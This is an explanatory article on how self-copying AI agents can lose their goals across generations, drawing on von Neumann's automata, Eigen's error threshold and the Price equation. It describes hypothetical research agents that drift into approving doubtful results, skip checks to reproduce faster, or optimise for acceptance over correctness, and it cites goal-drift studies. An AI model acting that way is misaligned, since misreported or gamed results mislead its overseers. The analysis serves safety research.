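# Goal fidelity across generations of self-copying digital agents

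## What it means for a copied agent to keep its goal

A self-copying agent is a program that acts towards a goal and produces other programs that can do the same, including copies of itself. Goal fidelity is the degree to which a descendant of such an agent pursues its ancestor's goal. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary biology, and the oldest experiments come from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. The concern about goal fidelity comes from AI safety, since people who give an agent a goal want to know whether its descendants will still pursue it.

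A successor is any agent that another agent has copied, built or trained, whether or not the two are identical. A lineage is a line of descent from one ancestor through its successive copies. Fidelity compares a descendant's goal with its ancestor's, so a close match to the parent is not enough. A hundred changes, each too small to notice from one generation to the next, can add up to a different goal. Fidelity does not measure whether a goal is good, so a lineage that perfectly preserves a harmful goal has high fidelity.

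The question became practical during 2026. Agents now routinely start other agents, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes agents that delegate hours of work in this way. Models also help build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude also graded the tasks. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, none of the measured work ran without people, but about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the rare misalignment of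 present models could compound as models build their successors.

### A research agent with a written goal

For example, a research agent that runs on a large language model might have a goal text of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits at eight bits per character. Its goal is to recheck published results in materials science by rerunning their calculations, report which results hold and which fail, and spend at most 10 hours of computing on each. The agent also keeps notes on what it has learned about doing the job. When it has more work than it can handle, it starts copies of itself. Each copy receives the goal text and the agent's current notes, and it may edit its notes before starting copies of its own.

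An agent's carrier is the part that stores its goal and passes it on to offspring. The obvious carrier here is the goal text, but the text does nothing alone. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent into an underlying model, a context (its prompt and memory), a set of tools, and an architecture that connects them. In the survey's formal definition, the agent's choice of action depends on both the model and the context. So the 1,000 characters of goal text have an effect only when a particular model reads them alongside particular notes, and changing the model or the notes can change what the agent does even if the text stays the same. Program code can also be a carrier, for instance if a line of code cuts off each calculation at 10 hours. So can model weights, the numbers set inside the model during training, since training leaves a model with leanings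 of its own.

The survey's notation places the goal outside the agent, as part of the task, such as a user's query. The agent may then rewrite its model, context, tools and architecture to score better on whatever tasks it receives. This suits a tool that regularly gets new assignments, but the research agent's lineage gets its assignment only once, at the start. From then on, the goal survives only in the parts that a self-improving agent is free to rewrite.

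Not every change in an agent reaches its carrier. Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if its updates persist and change how it acts, and inheritance needs a similar distinction. An odd idea that occurs to a copy during a task is passed on to its descendants if the copy writes it into the notes, but not if it vanishes when the task ends.

### Same bits, same test results, same aim

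People who say that a copy has "the same goal" as its ancestor may mean any of these:

1. *Identical bits.* The descendant's carrier matches the ancestor's exactly.
2. *Identical behaviour in tests.* Given a fixed set of trial tasks, the descendant does what the ancestor did.
3. *The same aim in new situations.* Where no test has gone, the descendant still works towards the same thing.

The number of bits that change in a copy is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes. In ASCII, the standard code for plain text, the digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, and so do the letters a and A. One flipped bit can therefore change the research agent's limit from 10 hours to 90, or harmlessly capitalize a letter in the middle of a word. Both copies match the original in 7,999 of 8,000 bits. Rephrasing the whole text could change thousands of bits and leave the agent's conduct exactly the same.

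An agent's conduct can also change while its goal text stays the same. For example, one copy might record the accurate and useful observation that reviewers send back reports of failed results and approve reports of confirmed ones. Its offspring read this note alongside the unchanged goal text and begin to lean towards counting doubtful results as confirmed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment. Its agents held firmly to a stock-trading goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given the working context of a weaker agent that had already strayed.

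An agent's notes are part of what carries its goal, so copies with different notes are not bit-for-bit identical. If the model, notes, code and text all match, the descendant has its ancestor's aim by construction, whatever that aim was. But an agent that can never change its notes can never learn from its work, so a lineage can keep complete identity only if it gives up on improving.

Tests of whether a copy has kept its goal can miss rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that as AI systems grow more complex, people can evaluate them only "phenotypically", by what they do, and that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If a copy goes wrong on one task in 10,000, it has a 99% chance of completing a test of 100 tasks without an error, but a population of such copies that does 10,000 tasks a day will fail about once a day.

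A rare mistake does not mean that a copied agent's goal has changed. A change is harder to detect when the ancestor's goal was to write correct reports and the copy's goal is to have its reports accepted. If reviewers catch every mistake, the two agents behave alike, so a test with such reviewers won't reveal the difference.

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which scores can improve while behaviour misses the target. Each individual inherits a probability of choosing one action over another. The environment rewards that action in a fixed share of generations, and a lineage grows fastest when its probability equals that share. Suppose the agents produce variants of themselves and keep whichever ones an evaluator scores highest, but someone has set the evaluator to the wrong share. Scores then improve as behaviour settles on the wrong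 share, and producing more variants gets it there sooner. If the true share is 80% and the evaluator's is 60%, the lineage ends up with excellent scores but, by the model's measure of lost growth, falls about 9% further behind a well-adapted lineage in every generation.

This theorem describes a very simple world, so it doesn't show how often real evaluators go wrong. The model also differs from the research agent's case because its true target is growth itself. Natural selection, acting on real outcomes, can therefore slowly repair the damage that a bad evaluator does. The research agent can't rely on this repair, because what helps its copies multiply may not be what its goal text asks for, and selection may pull them away from that goal.

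Goal fidelity in the full sense means that a copy has the same aim as the original. Identical bits are one way to secure this, and test results are evidence of it. The aim is the hardest of the three to check. A computer can compare 8,000 bits in an instant and run a test suite in hours, but nobody can test a descendant in every situation it might meet.

### How a goal changes down a lineage

An accidental copying error can change an agent's goal. A storage fault might flip a bit, or the agent might retype its goal text from memory instead of copying the file and drop a clause. The agent both follows this text as an instruction and duplicates it as data, so an error in the duplicate becomes an instruction for the next generation. The description in John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself has the same two uses.

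A parent can also rewrite what its offspring inherit. The remark about reviewers was a deliberate change of this kind, but its effect on the goal was unintended. Deliberate edits often have such effects. For example, a parent that shortens its notes to save space may cut the one sentence that kept its copies honest. Biologists usually reserve the word "mutation" for accidents, but for agents it is more useful to apply it to any heritable difference between parent and offspring, because offspring inherit accidents and edits in the same way.

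Unequal reproduction, by contrast, can change the typical agent without changing any individual agent. If some copies have careful notes and others have hasty ones, and those with hasty notes leave more descendants, the typical agent becomes hastier even though each one is faithful to its own parent. Comparing every offspring with its parent would not reveal the change.

These routes differ greatly in speed. Lo and Zhao compare a population that changes only by natural selection with one whose members also pass on what they learn and one whose members generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the self-directed population adapts fastest and the one that relies on selection alone slowest. Selection can take arbitrarily long if the favoured behaviour starts out rare. They credit the idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected artificial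 organisms to evolve far faster than living ones because acquired traits would pass on directly and design would replace random variation. A parent that rewrites its offspring can repair a damaged goal or damage a sound one in a single generation.

### Chance, selection and "goal drift"

Unequal reproduction has two causes. One is random drift, a change in what a population inherits that comes from chance and not from any reproductive advantage. Suppose there are 20 copies of the research agent, ten with careful notes and ten with hasty notes. A power cut stops eight of them, by chance six careful and two hasty. Four careful and eight hasty copies remain, so the hasty share has risen from a half to two thirds, although haste did not help any copy survive.

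In a second history, the same 20 copies start again with no power cut, and every copy starts one new copy each time it finishes a task. Careful copies need ten hours for a task and hasty ones need five. After ten hours, the ten careful copies have become 20 and the ten hasty ones have become 40. The hasty share is again two thirds, but this time because of haste. This is selection, which is change that occurs because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Someone who knew only the final shares, and not the number of copies, could not tell which history had happened. Repeating each history would reveal the difference, because power cuts would strike the careful copies in some runs and the hasty ones in others, while faster work would increase the hasty share every time.

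Papers on language models use "goal drift" in yet another sense. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions, whatever the cause. The study tested single agents over working contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and no agent copied itself. The drift was often not random, because the experimenters pushed the agents towards a competing goal, and all the agents they tested drifted more under such pressure. If an agent drifts during use and then passes its context to a copy, the copy inherits that drift as a mutation.

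### The conditions for Darwinian evolution

Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, heritable variation, and differences in reproduction that depend on that variation. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives the customary list of variation, heredity and differential reproduction, drawing on the biologist Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. These conditions do not include DNA or life.

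Whether the research agent meets the conditions for natural selection depends on its set-up. If every copy must keep its goal text and notes unchanged, there is no heritable variation to select from. If copies may edit their notes but a fixed timetable decides how many offspring each one starts, the copies vary but no variant has a reproductive advantage, so only chance can change the mix. If copies can edit their notes and multiply whenever they finish a task, all the conditions hold, even if nobody intended selection to occur. If the hasty copies then save their five hours by skipping the doubtful checks, the population evolves away from its goal even though every member still carries all 8,000 bits of the goal text intact.

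Some biologists do not think Darwinian evolution requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) defines it as any change in the distribution of variation caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness. In the paper's simulations, populations evolve although none of their members reproduces. Rainey is stricter, and argues that AI systems that people retrain and update show "persistence without descent" and accumulate changes in a Lamarckian way while remaining largely outside the Darwinian domain. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, but in practice an operator who forbids copying and shuts down slow agents still favours hasty ones.

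It also matters whether people or the environment select the copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, take up a distinction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew between "breeder" settings, where people choose which copies reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, where the environment determines which ones spread. In an ecosystem, the copies that spread are those that are good at getting themselves run. Breeding at least leaves someone able to stop the process, but Müller and colleagues hold that it can still go wrong because a breeder, like the environment, can select only on behaviour. An operator who lets the best-scoring research agents reproduce is selecting for high scores, and will get honest rechecking only to the extent that the scores depend on it.

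## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself

Whether a line of machines can keep its goal depends first on whether machines can reproduce without getting simpler. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their remote descendants may be far more so. In the 1940s there was good reason to doubt that machines could do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another machine would seem to need a full plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, which would always make it more complicated than what it builds. A line of such machines would get simpler with every generation until it could build nothing.

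The mathematician John von Neumann took up machine self-reproduction in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. In *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) divide his problem into how a machine can produce something at least as complicated as itself and how complexity can then grow over many generations. His interest was partly practical. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that could solve hard scientific and engineering problems and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

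### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. He asked whether someone could assemble a machine from these parts that would then gather more of them and build another machine exactly like itself. The parts should be simpler than whole organisms, which would leave nothing to explain, but more complex than atoms, which would turn the question into one about physics and chemistry.

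His answer borrowed from Alan Turing, who had shown about twelve years earlier that a single computing machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. Turing's machines only make marks on a tape. Von Neumann needed machines whose output is other machines, and his design has these components:

- A, the constructor, builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- B, the copier, duplicates any description it receives.
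- C, the controller, sets A to work and then B, inserts the duplicate description into the new machine, and releases it.
- F is any additional machinery, for tasks other than reproduction.

Write D for A, B and C together, and I(X) for the description of a machine X. Given I(X), the constructor builds X, the copier duplicates I(X), and the controller joins the two:

D with I(X) produces X with I(X).

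X can be any machine, so let it be D:

D with I(D) produces D with I(D).

The product now matches the producer, although neither A, B nor C can reproduce alone. To include the additional machinery, the designer writes a description of all four components, I(D+F). In the 1948 lecture F is a by-product, something the machine makes besides its offspring. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp (2001), in *Who Needs Genomes?*, treat it as part of the machine's own body:

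D+F with I(D+F) produces D+F with I(D+F).

Their version suits an agent better, because F then covers everything that the agent does apart from copying itself.

### One description, used twice

The description has to specify the whole offspring, including the offspring's own description. It would therefore seem to have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. If the body takes 1,000 symbols to describe, a description that also spelled itself out symbol by symbol would need a length L equal to 1,000 + L, which no finite length satisfies.

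Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the same description in two ways. The constructor interprets it to build a body, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. The description therefore has to cover only the body, so 1,000 symbols are enough. The reasoning isn't circular, because the designer can specify A, B and C completely before writing I(D), and attaching I(D) doesn't change them.

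Living cells turned out to use DNA in both of these ways, copying it for their offspring and translating it into proteins. As McMullin and his co-authors point out, von Neumann had his scheme about five years before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA.

Before he died in 1957, von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid of cells instead of in a reservoir. One machine with its description would have filled about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. The first implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995.

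### The threshold of complexity

The constructor can build machines larger than itself because a larger machine requires a longer description but no change to the constructor. From this, von Neumann conjectured that what he called "complication" probably degenerates below some minimum level, so that every machine can make only simpler ones. Above that level, he thought, machines can reproduce themselves or build something more complicated. He had no proper measure of complication, but in lectures the following year he guessed that the minimum would be millions of elementary parts.

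Barry McMullin argued in an essay in 2000 that the growth of complexity was von Neumann's real subject. In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa (2011) present the paradox as the question of how any seed machine, whatever its origin, can give rise, directly or through its descendants, to machines arbitrarily more complex than itself. Self-reproduction is then the special case in which a machine reads a description of itself. The physicist Freeman Dyson drew a similar lesson in 1979, that evolution can modify and extend the instructions without having to redesign the basic machinery.

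The guess of millions of parts deserves little weight. McMullin and Hasegawa note that in Avida, an artificial world of small programs, 15 instructions are enough for a program to copy itself, because the world's designers made copying easy. The number of parts needed depends largely on what the surroundings supply. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call an automaton reliable or unreliable without saying where it operates. On an ordinary computer, a program can duplicate a file with one command, so the threshold is hardly an obstacle to software that only needs to copy itself.

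Crossing the complexity threshold doesn't guarantee that a lineage keeps its goal, either. Its complexity can hold steady or grow while F changes into machinery for some other purpose.

### Where an error strikes

Suppose F includes a timer that stops each calculation after 10 hours, like the limit in the research agent's goal text, and an error changes the 10 to 90.

If the error affects only the timer in one machine's body, that machine overruns but its offspring do not, because the constructor builds them from the description and never examines the parent's timer. McMullin and colleagues stress that an offspring's body resembles its parent's only because the parent's description happens to encode that body accurately. Damage to the constructor, copier or controller is more serious and will usually stop the machine from reproducing. But a copier that works badly can write errors into the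 descriptions it passes on, and the fault in one body then permanently changes its descendants.

If the error is in the description of F, the offspring gets a 90-hour timer and a description that specifies 90 hours, as does every later generation. Reproduction goes on as before. Von Neumann called this "the typical non-lethal mutant".

The timing of such an error affects how it can be detected. In the 1948 design, the constructor finishes before the copier starts. If the copier makes the error, the offspring has a sound 10-hour timer, built from the original description, but carries a faulty description for the next generation. It will pass any test of its timekeeping, and its own offspring will be the first to overrun. Comparing its description with its parent's would expose the error at once.

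An error in the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile, because its constructor, copier or controller is defective. Von Neumann thought this always happened. McMullin and colleagues agree only that it is typical, and they found exceptions when they tried a design of this kind in Tierra, another artificial world of programs.

An inherited error in the constructor can change a machine's goal without changing the goal's description. Suppose the constructor reads descriptions through a table that assigns a part to each symbol, and an error changes the part for one symbol. If that symbol occurs in the description of the constructor (A), the copier (B) or the controller (C), the line will probably fail. If it occurs only in the description of F, the additional machine that carries the goal, the line continues, but later generations build a different F from the same description.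 Detecting the change would require checking the constructor as well as the description.

Yinusa and Nehaniv (2011), in *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, changed the description in a simulated machine of von Neumann's type and followed the effects over later generations. According to a review by Sayama and Nehaniv, some changes were lethal or left reproduction unfinished, others were neutral and passed to descendants, and some led to a more complex lineage. The experimenters chose the changes themselves, so the results show that each outcome can happen but not how often accidental changes would produce it.

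### What the design does to a goal

An agent's goal belongs with the additional machinery, F, since the machine can reproduce without it. A machine whose constructor, copier or controller fails leaves no descendants, so each generation tests those parts but not F.

Suppose a description has 10,000 symbols, 9,000 for D and 1,000 for F, and an error is equally likely in each. On average, nine errors in ten then affect the reproductive machinery. If all of those errors make the machine sterile, living descendants can inherit errors only in the 1,000 symbols for F. After many generations, their reproductive machinery could be flawless and their goal badly corrupted. A long line of successful copies would therefore be no evidence that the goal had survived.

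Von Neumann wanted F to be able to change, because he hoped for descendants that could do harder tasks than their ancestors. He made the capacity for inheritable mutation part of what he meant by self-reproduction, which ruled out growing crystals. Sayama and Nehaniv call the production of exact copies "self-replication" instead. A machine that could only make exact copies would fail von Neumann's criterion, although its goal fidelity would be perfect.

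A designer who wants F to stay the same therefore has to add to von Neumann's design, which has no step that compares the duplicate description with the original and no system of self-maintenance. The design also doesn't tie the goal to the constructor. A designer could try to tie them so closely that any change in one would break the other, so that machines with altered goals could not reproduce.

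### Copying by self-inspection

A program can also reproduce without a separate description, by reading and copying its own body. McMullin and colleagues call this template reproduction and give photocopying and disk copying as examples.

Von Neumann had two reasons for preferring to copy from a description rather than by examining the machine itself. A working machine may change while the copier is examining it, so even a copier that makes no mistakes can produce something unlike the original. And a copier can inspect a chain of parts from end to end, but it can't reach the inside of a solid machine without taking it apart. These are real obstacles for physical machines and living things, but McMullin and colleagues observe that they need not apply to software, because a program can read any location in a computer's memory without disturbing it.

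With self-inspection, offspring inherit changes that the parent has undergone. If the parent's timer has slipped to 90 hours by the time it copies itself, its offspring get 90-hour timers. If the parent used a separate description instead, its offspring would not inherit the slip. A goal is therefore safer in a description that the machine's daily work cannot alter. In the research agent's lineage, this protects a goal text that each copy takes from a sealed file, but not the notes that each copy edits as it works.

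But self-inspection removes one source of change. A program that copies its own body has no description to decode, so an exact copy on the same kind of computer is the same program. In von Neumann's design, the effect of a description depends on the constructor that reads it, and the constructor can change. McMullin and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since a lineage that can alter how it reads its descriptions might evolve in ways that a plain self-copier can't. The same kind of change could also alter a goal that someone is trying to preserve.

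An agent that runs on a language model inherits in both ways. Its files are passed to its copies without being read, as in self-inspection, and the model that interprets those files serves as the constructor.

A lineage may not keep the method of inheritance it started with. When McMullin and Hasegawa put a program of von Neumann's type into Avida, its descendants soon lost the separate description and went back to copying themselves directly, which saved them the work of decoding.

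## The mathematics of copying errors, chance and selection

The research agent's goal text is 8,000 bits long, and any of those bits can be miscopied each time the agent copies itself. Population genetics, the mathematics of how inherited traits change in populations, provides ways to estimate how long the text will last and how quickly an altered version can replace it. Biologists developed this theory mainly for genes that change by accident, so it suits copying errors better than deliberate edits, though parts of it apply to both.

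### The chance that a copy is exact

Suppose that each symbol has the same small probability u of changing whenever an agent copies its text, and that errors strike symbols independently. A text of L symbols then comes through intact with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L.

Q is the copy fidelity, the share of an agent's offspring that are exact copies. If an agent copies 8,000 bits with an illustrative error rate of one in a million per bit, Q is about 0.992, so about one copy in 125 contains an error. The error rate could be much higher for an agent that retypes its text from memory, and it can be far lower when software checks each finished copy.

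The probability that a chain of copies is still exact after t generations is Q^t. For the research agent, this is about 45% after 100 generations and 0.03% after 1,000. Q^t is very close to e^(−uLt), so halving the length of the text helps as much as halving the error rate, and a goal of 500 characters stays exact for about twice as many generations, on average, as one of 1,000.

Many errors don't change the meaning. If only one in ten changes it, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations without a meaning-changing error is 45%, compared with 0.03% if every error counted. But this calculation treats each error separately. On average, 1,000 generations produce eight errors, and errors that are harmless individually may be confusing together.

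These figures are for a single line of descent, but a population has many lines, and some stay exact much longer than others. Whether exact copies last in the population depends on how well they reproduce compared with altered ones.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a self-copying molecule can preserve at a given error rate. Suppose that an exact copy of the original leaves s times as many offspring as an altered copy. Only a fraction Q of those offspring are exact, so exact copies multiply sQ times as fast as altered ones. The original persists only if

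sQ > 1.

With the research agent's text and error rate, s must exceed about 1.008, so agents with the exact text must reproduce more than about 0.8% faster than the others. If they reproduce twice as fast, the text can be up to about 693,000 bits long. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) expresses the same condition as a minimum fidelity per symbol, which is the L-th root of 1/s.

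For a text longer than that, exact copies need a larger reproductive advantage. At a fixed error rate, the advantage needed grows exponentially with length, as *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* points out. A text ten times as long, about 6.9 million bits, would survive only if exact copies reproduced more than 1,000 times as fast as altered ones. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes why Eigen saw a paradox here for the origin of life. Without enzymes to correct errors, the first self-copying molecules had to be short, but short molecules could not encode such enzymes. Software avoids the paradox because its designers can supply error correction from the start.

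While sQ is above 1, the share of exact copies in a large population settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1), which falls gradually to zero as sQ approaches 1. With the research agent's Q, the share is 98% if exact copies reproduce twice as fast and 20% if they reproduce 1% faster, but they disappear if they reproduce only 0.5% faster.

A population can survive the loss of its faithful copies. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this "error catastrophe" from extinction, which happens only when even the best variant can no longer replace itself. Past the error threshold, altered copies keep reproducing, so an operator who only counted running agents would not notice the loss.

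Bull and his co-authors compare variants by replacement rate, which is the number of offspring multiplied by the share that escape harmful mutation. Suppose agents with a long, fragile set of instructions leave three offspring each, half of them sound, while agents with a short, sturdy set leave two, 90% of them sound. The sturdy agents win, with a replacement rate of 1.8 against 1.5, although they reproduce more slowly. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed it with self-copying programs.

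The simple threshold formula depends on several assumptions:

- One sequence reproduces best and all others are equally inferior. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) traces this "single peak" simplification to Swetina and Schuster.
- The population is very large, so chance plays no part.
- Errors never restore the original, and copies never exchange pieces of text.
- A variant's rate of reproduction does not depend on how common it is.

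The last assumption is doubtful for agents that compete for the same tasks, since haste may give an agent less of an advantage once every agent is hasty. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, warns that the theory's conclusions do not apply in such cases.

Wilke also cited a proof by Wagner and Krall to argue that there is no error threshold if some mutants cannot reproduce. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof assumes sequences lie along a line and each can mutate only into its neighbour. They concluded that a threshold does exist without that restriction. Their setting is closer to that of a goal text, where an error can change any of 8,000 bits.

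For goal fidelity, the value of s matters more than this dispute. Selection preserves a text only to the extent that the text helps its carriers reproduce. If an agent's goal does not affect how fast it reproduces, s is 1 and sQ equals Q, which is below 1 at any error rate above zero. Lowering the error rate then delays the loss of the original but cannot prevent it. If faithful agents reproduce more slowly than unfaithful ones, the original disappears sooner.

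### Changes that make no difference to reproduction

Biologists call a change neutral if it has no effect on reproduction. In a population of N research agents, copying introduces about 0.008 × N altered texts per generation. If the changes are neutral, each altered text has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing all the others, which biologists call fixation. Multiplying the two numbers cancels N, so altered texts become fixed at a rate of 0.008 per generation, or about once in 125 generations, in a population of any size.

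Tracing ancestry backwards gives the same answer. All current agents share a most recent common ancestor, and a single chain of copies connects it to the original. Errors enter this chain at the usual rate of one in 125 copies, and every current agent inherits them.

Running more copies doesn't slow neutral change unless someone compares the copies and restores the original. But each replacement takes longer in a larger population. In the standard model, a neutral variant that spreads from one agent to all N takes about 2N generations to do so, so a large population carries many versions at once, while a small one is usually more uniform. A uniform population can look stable even though its text has already changed several times.

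Selection reliably removes a change that slightly hinders reproduction only if the disadvantage is greater than roughly 1/N, where N is the population size. A change that reduces an agent's offspring by 0.5% behaves almost like a neutral one in a population of 100 agents, but selection will usually eliminate it in a population of 10,000.

### How fast a favoured variant spreads

If a variant leaves 1% more offspring than the other agents, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by 1% in each generation. To rise from 0.1% of the population to half, the variant has to go from a ratio of 1 to 999 to a ratio of 1 to 1. The number of generations is

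ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694.

A variant that leaves 10% more offspring than its rivals takes about 73 generations to go from one in 1,000 to half the population, and one that leaves twice as many takes ten. In the earlier example, the ratio of hasty research agents to careful ones doubled every ten hours. At that rate, hasty agents would make the same rise in about 100 hours.

The spread follows an S-shaped curve, which Wilke derives from Eigen's equations by setting the mutation rate to zero. Much of the time passes while the variant is still rare. With a 1% advantage, it takes about 232 generations to grow from 0.1% to 1% of the population. Someone who first notices it at 1% then has about 460 generations before it reaches half. That falls to 48 generations with a 10% advantage, and to about seven if the variant leaves twice as many offspring.

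Most favoured variants die out by chance while they are still rare. If agents' numbers of offspring vary at random as standard models assume, a variant that starts as one agent with a 1% advantage has about a 98% chance of dying out, usually within a few generations. But if the same change keeps arising, it will take hold about one time in 50. The change arises more often in a large population, so it tends to take hold sooner. This is a disadvantage of size if the variants that reproduce best neglect the goal.

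### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

A small population can lose its best members by chance even when selection favours them. Suppose each additional error in an agent's text slightly reduces the agent's reproduction. Some agents will have no errors, some one, some two and so on. If every error-free agent dies without leaving an exact copy, the agents with one error become the best available, until chance eliminates them too. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, and each loss of the best remaining group is a "click". *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* explains that a click is permanent without recombination, which joins the sound parts of different sequences, because back mutation is too unlikely to recreate the lost type in a long sequence.

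In the standard model of the ratchet, the expected share of error-free agents is e^(−U/h), where U is the average number of new errors per copy and h is the fraction of its offspring an agent loses per error. For the research agent, U is 0.008. If h is 0.002, about 1.8% of agents are error-free. That is 18 agents in a population of 1,000 but only about two in one of 100, where chance will soon eliminate them.

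The ratchet can drive a population to extinction. As errors accumulate, agents reproduce less well and the population shrinks. Chance has more influence in a smaller population, so the ratchet clicks faster. This spiral is called *mutational meltdown*, and *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* treats it as one way a high mutation rate can destroy an asexual population. According to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, experimenters have seen RNA molecules, viruses, bacteria and yeast decay as the ratchet predicts.

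Wilke distinguishes the ratchet and meltdown from Eigen's threshold. The ratchet requires a finite population, whereas the threshold exists even in an infinite one. Meltdown also requires a population that can shrink. If an operator always restarts enough agents to keep 100 running, the population will not die out, but errors can still accumulate and make the agents worse at their work.

The ratchet and meltdown are probably less dangerous to a goal than neutral change or selection. A population of agents can escape the ratchet by reloading a saved original or by letting copies with errors in different places exchange intact passages. Meltdown happens only when errors interfere with reproduction, so it doesn't threaten a lineage that copies itself flawlessly while pursuing the wrong goal.

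### The Price equation

The research agents' population can change because some agents leave more descendants or because descendants differ from their parents. Around 1970 George Price found an equation that separates these causes for any trait that someone can measure:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

- z is the trait, for instance the share of doubtful results that an agent rechecks in full.
- w is the number of descendants that an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
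- Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if agents with a high z tend to leave more descendants and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz is the average z of an agent's descendants minus the agent's own z.
- E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz over all agents, so parents with many descendants count for more.

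The covariance measures selection, and E(w Δz) measures change during transmission. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation from the definition of an average in a few lines of algebra, without assumptions about genes or how inheritance works.

Suppose that in the earlier population of ten careful and ten hasty agents, careful ones recheck 90% of doubtful results and hasty ones 50%, for an average of 70%. After ten hours each careful agent has become two and each hasty agent four, counting the original among its own descendants. The average number of descendants is three, and the covariance between recheck rate and number of descendants is −0.2. If every agent passes on its habits unchanged, the average recheck rate changes by −0.2/3, a fall of 6.7 percentage points to 63.3%.

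Now suppose that every agent also adds a reminder to its notes that makes it and its copies recheck 10 percentage points more of the doubtful results. Transmission then adds 10 points to the average, while selection still subtracts 6.7. The average rises to 73.3%, so the population becomes more careful even though the hasty agents are spreading.

Deliberate rewriting therefore belongs in the transmission term, along with everything else that makes descendants differ from their parents. Frank stresses that this term covers every influence that the selection term leaves out. If the supplier updates the underlying model and all the agents become more careless, that change goes there too. The equation can't separate accidents, edits and model updates, so an operator would need records of what each agent changed to tell them apart.

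The covariance calculated from a single history also does not separate selection from chance. In the earlier power cut, haste helped no agent, yet the change was the same −6.7 points.

The weighting by descendants matters when damaged agents rarely reproduce. Frank gives the example of sick individuals who would pass on badly distorted traits but have no offspring, so they contribute nothing to E(w Δz). An alternative form of the equation uses the plain average of Δz, which counts their distortions and then cancels them in the selection term. That form is useful for studying how well agents copy, while Price's version is useful for tracking what the next generation inherits.

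Fidelity can also fall without changing the average. Suppose copying errors are equally likely to raise or lower the research agent's 10-hour limit. The average limit stays at 10 hours while individual agents' limits drift further from it. Setting z to the squared distance from the original limit reveals the loss, because errors in either direction increase it. Frank uses squared distances in this way to study how selection keeps a trait near its best value.

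Change in transmission can outweigh selection. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. Songs became simpler in much the same way under three sets of rules. In the first, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to forget details. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but forgetting still made the songs simpler.

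A population of research agents could become careless in different ways that need different remedies. Changing which agents reproduce would help if the careless ones were multiplying fastest, but would do little if parents were editing instructions to be careful out of their offspring's notes.

Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call the Price equation the equivalent of a tautology and complain that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank had also called it a mathematical tautology, and he accepts that it only rewrites the total change in another form. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, values it mainly as a general theory of selection and less as a way to predict evolution. The critics are right that it can't forecast where the research agents' goal will go, since both terms can change with every generation. But it can show what has already changed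 the population if someone has recorded which agent descends from which and measured the trait in both generations. Such records are easier to keep for software than for most living things.

### When parents edit their offspring on purpose

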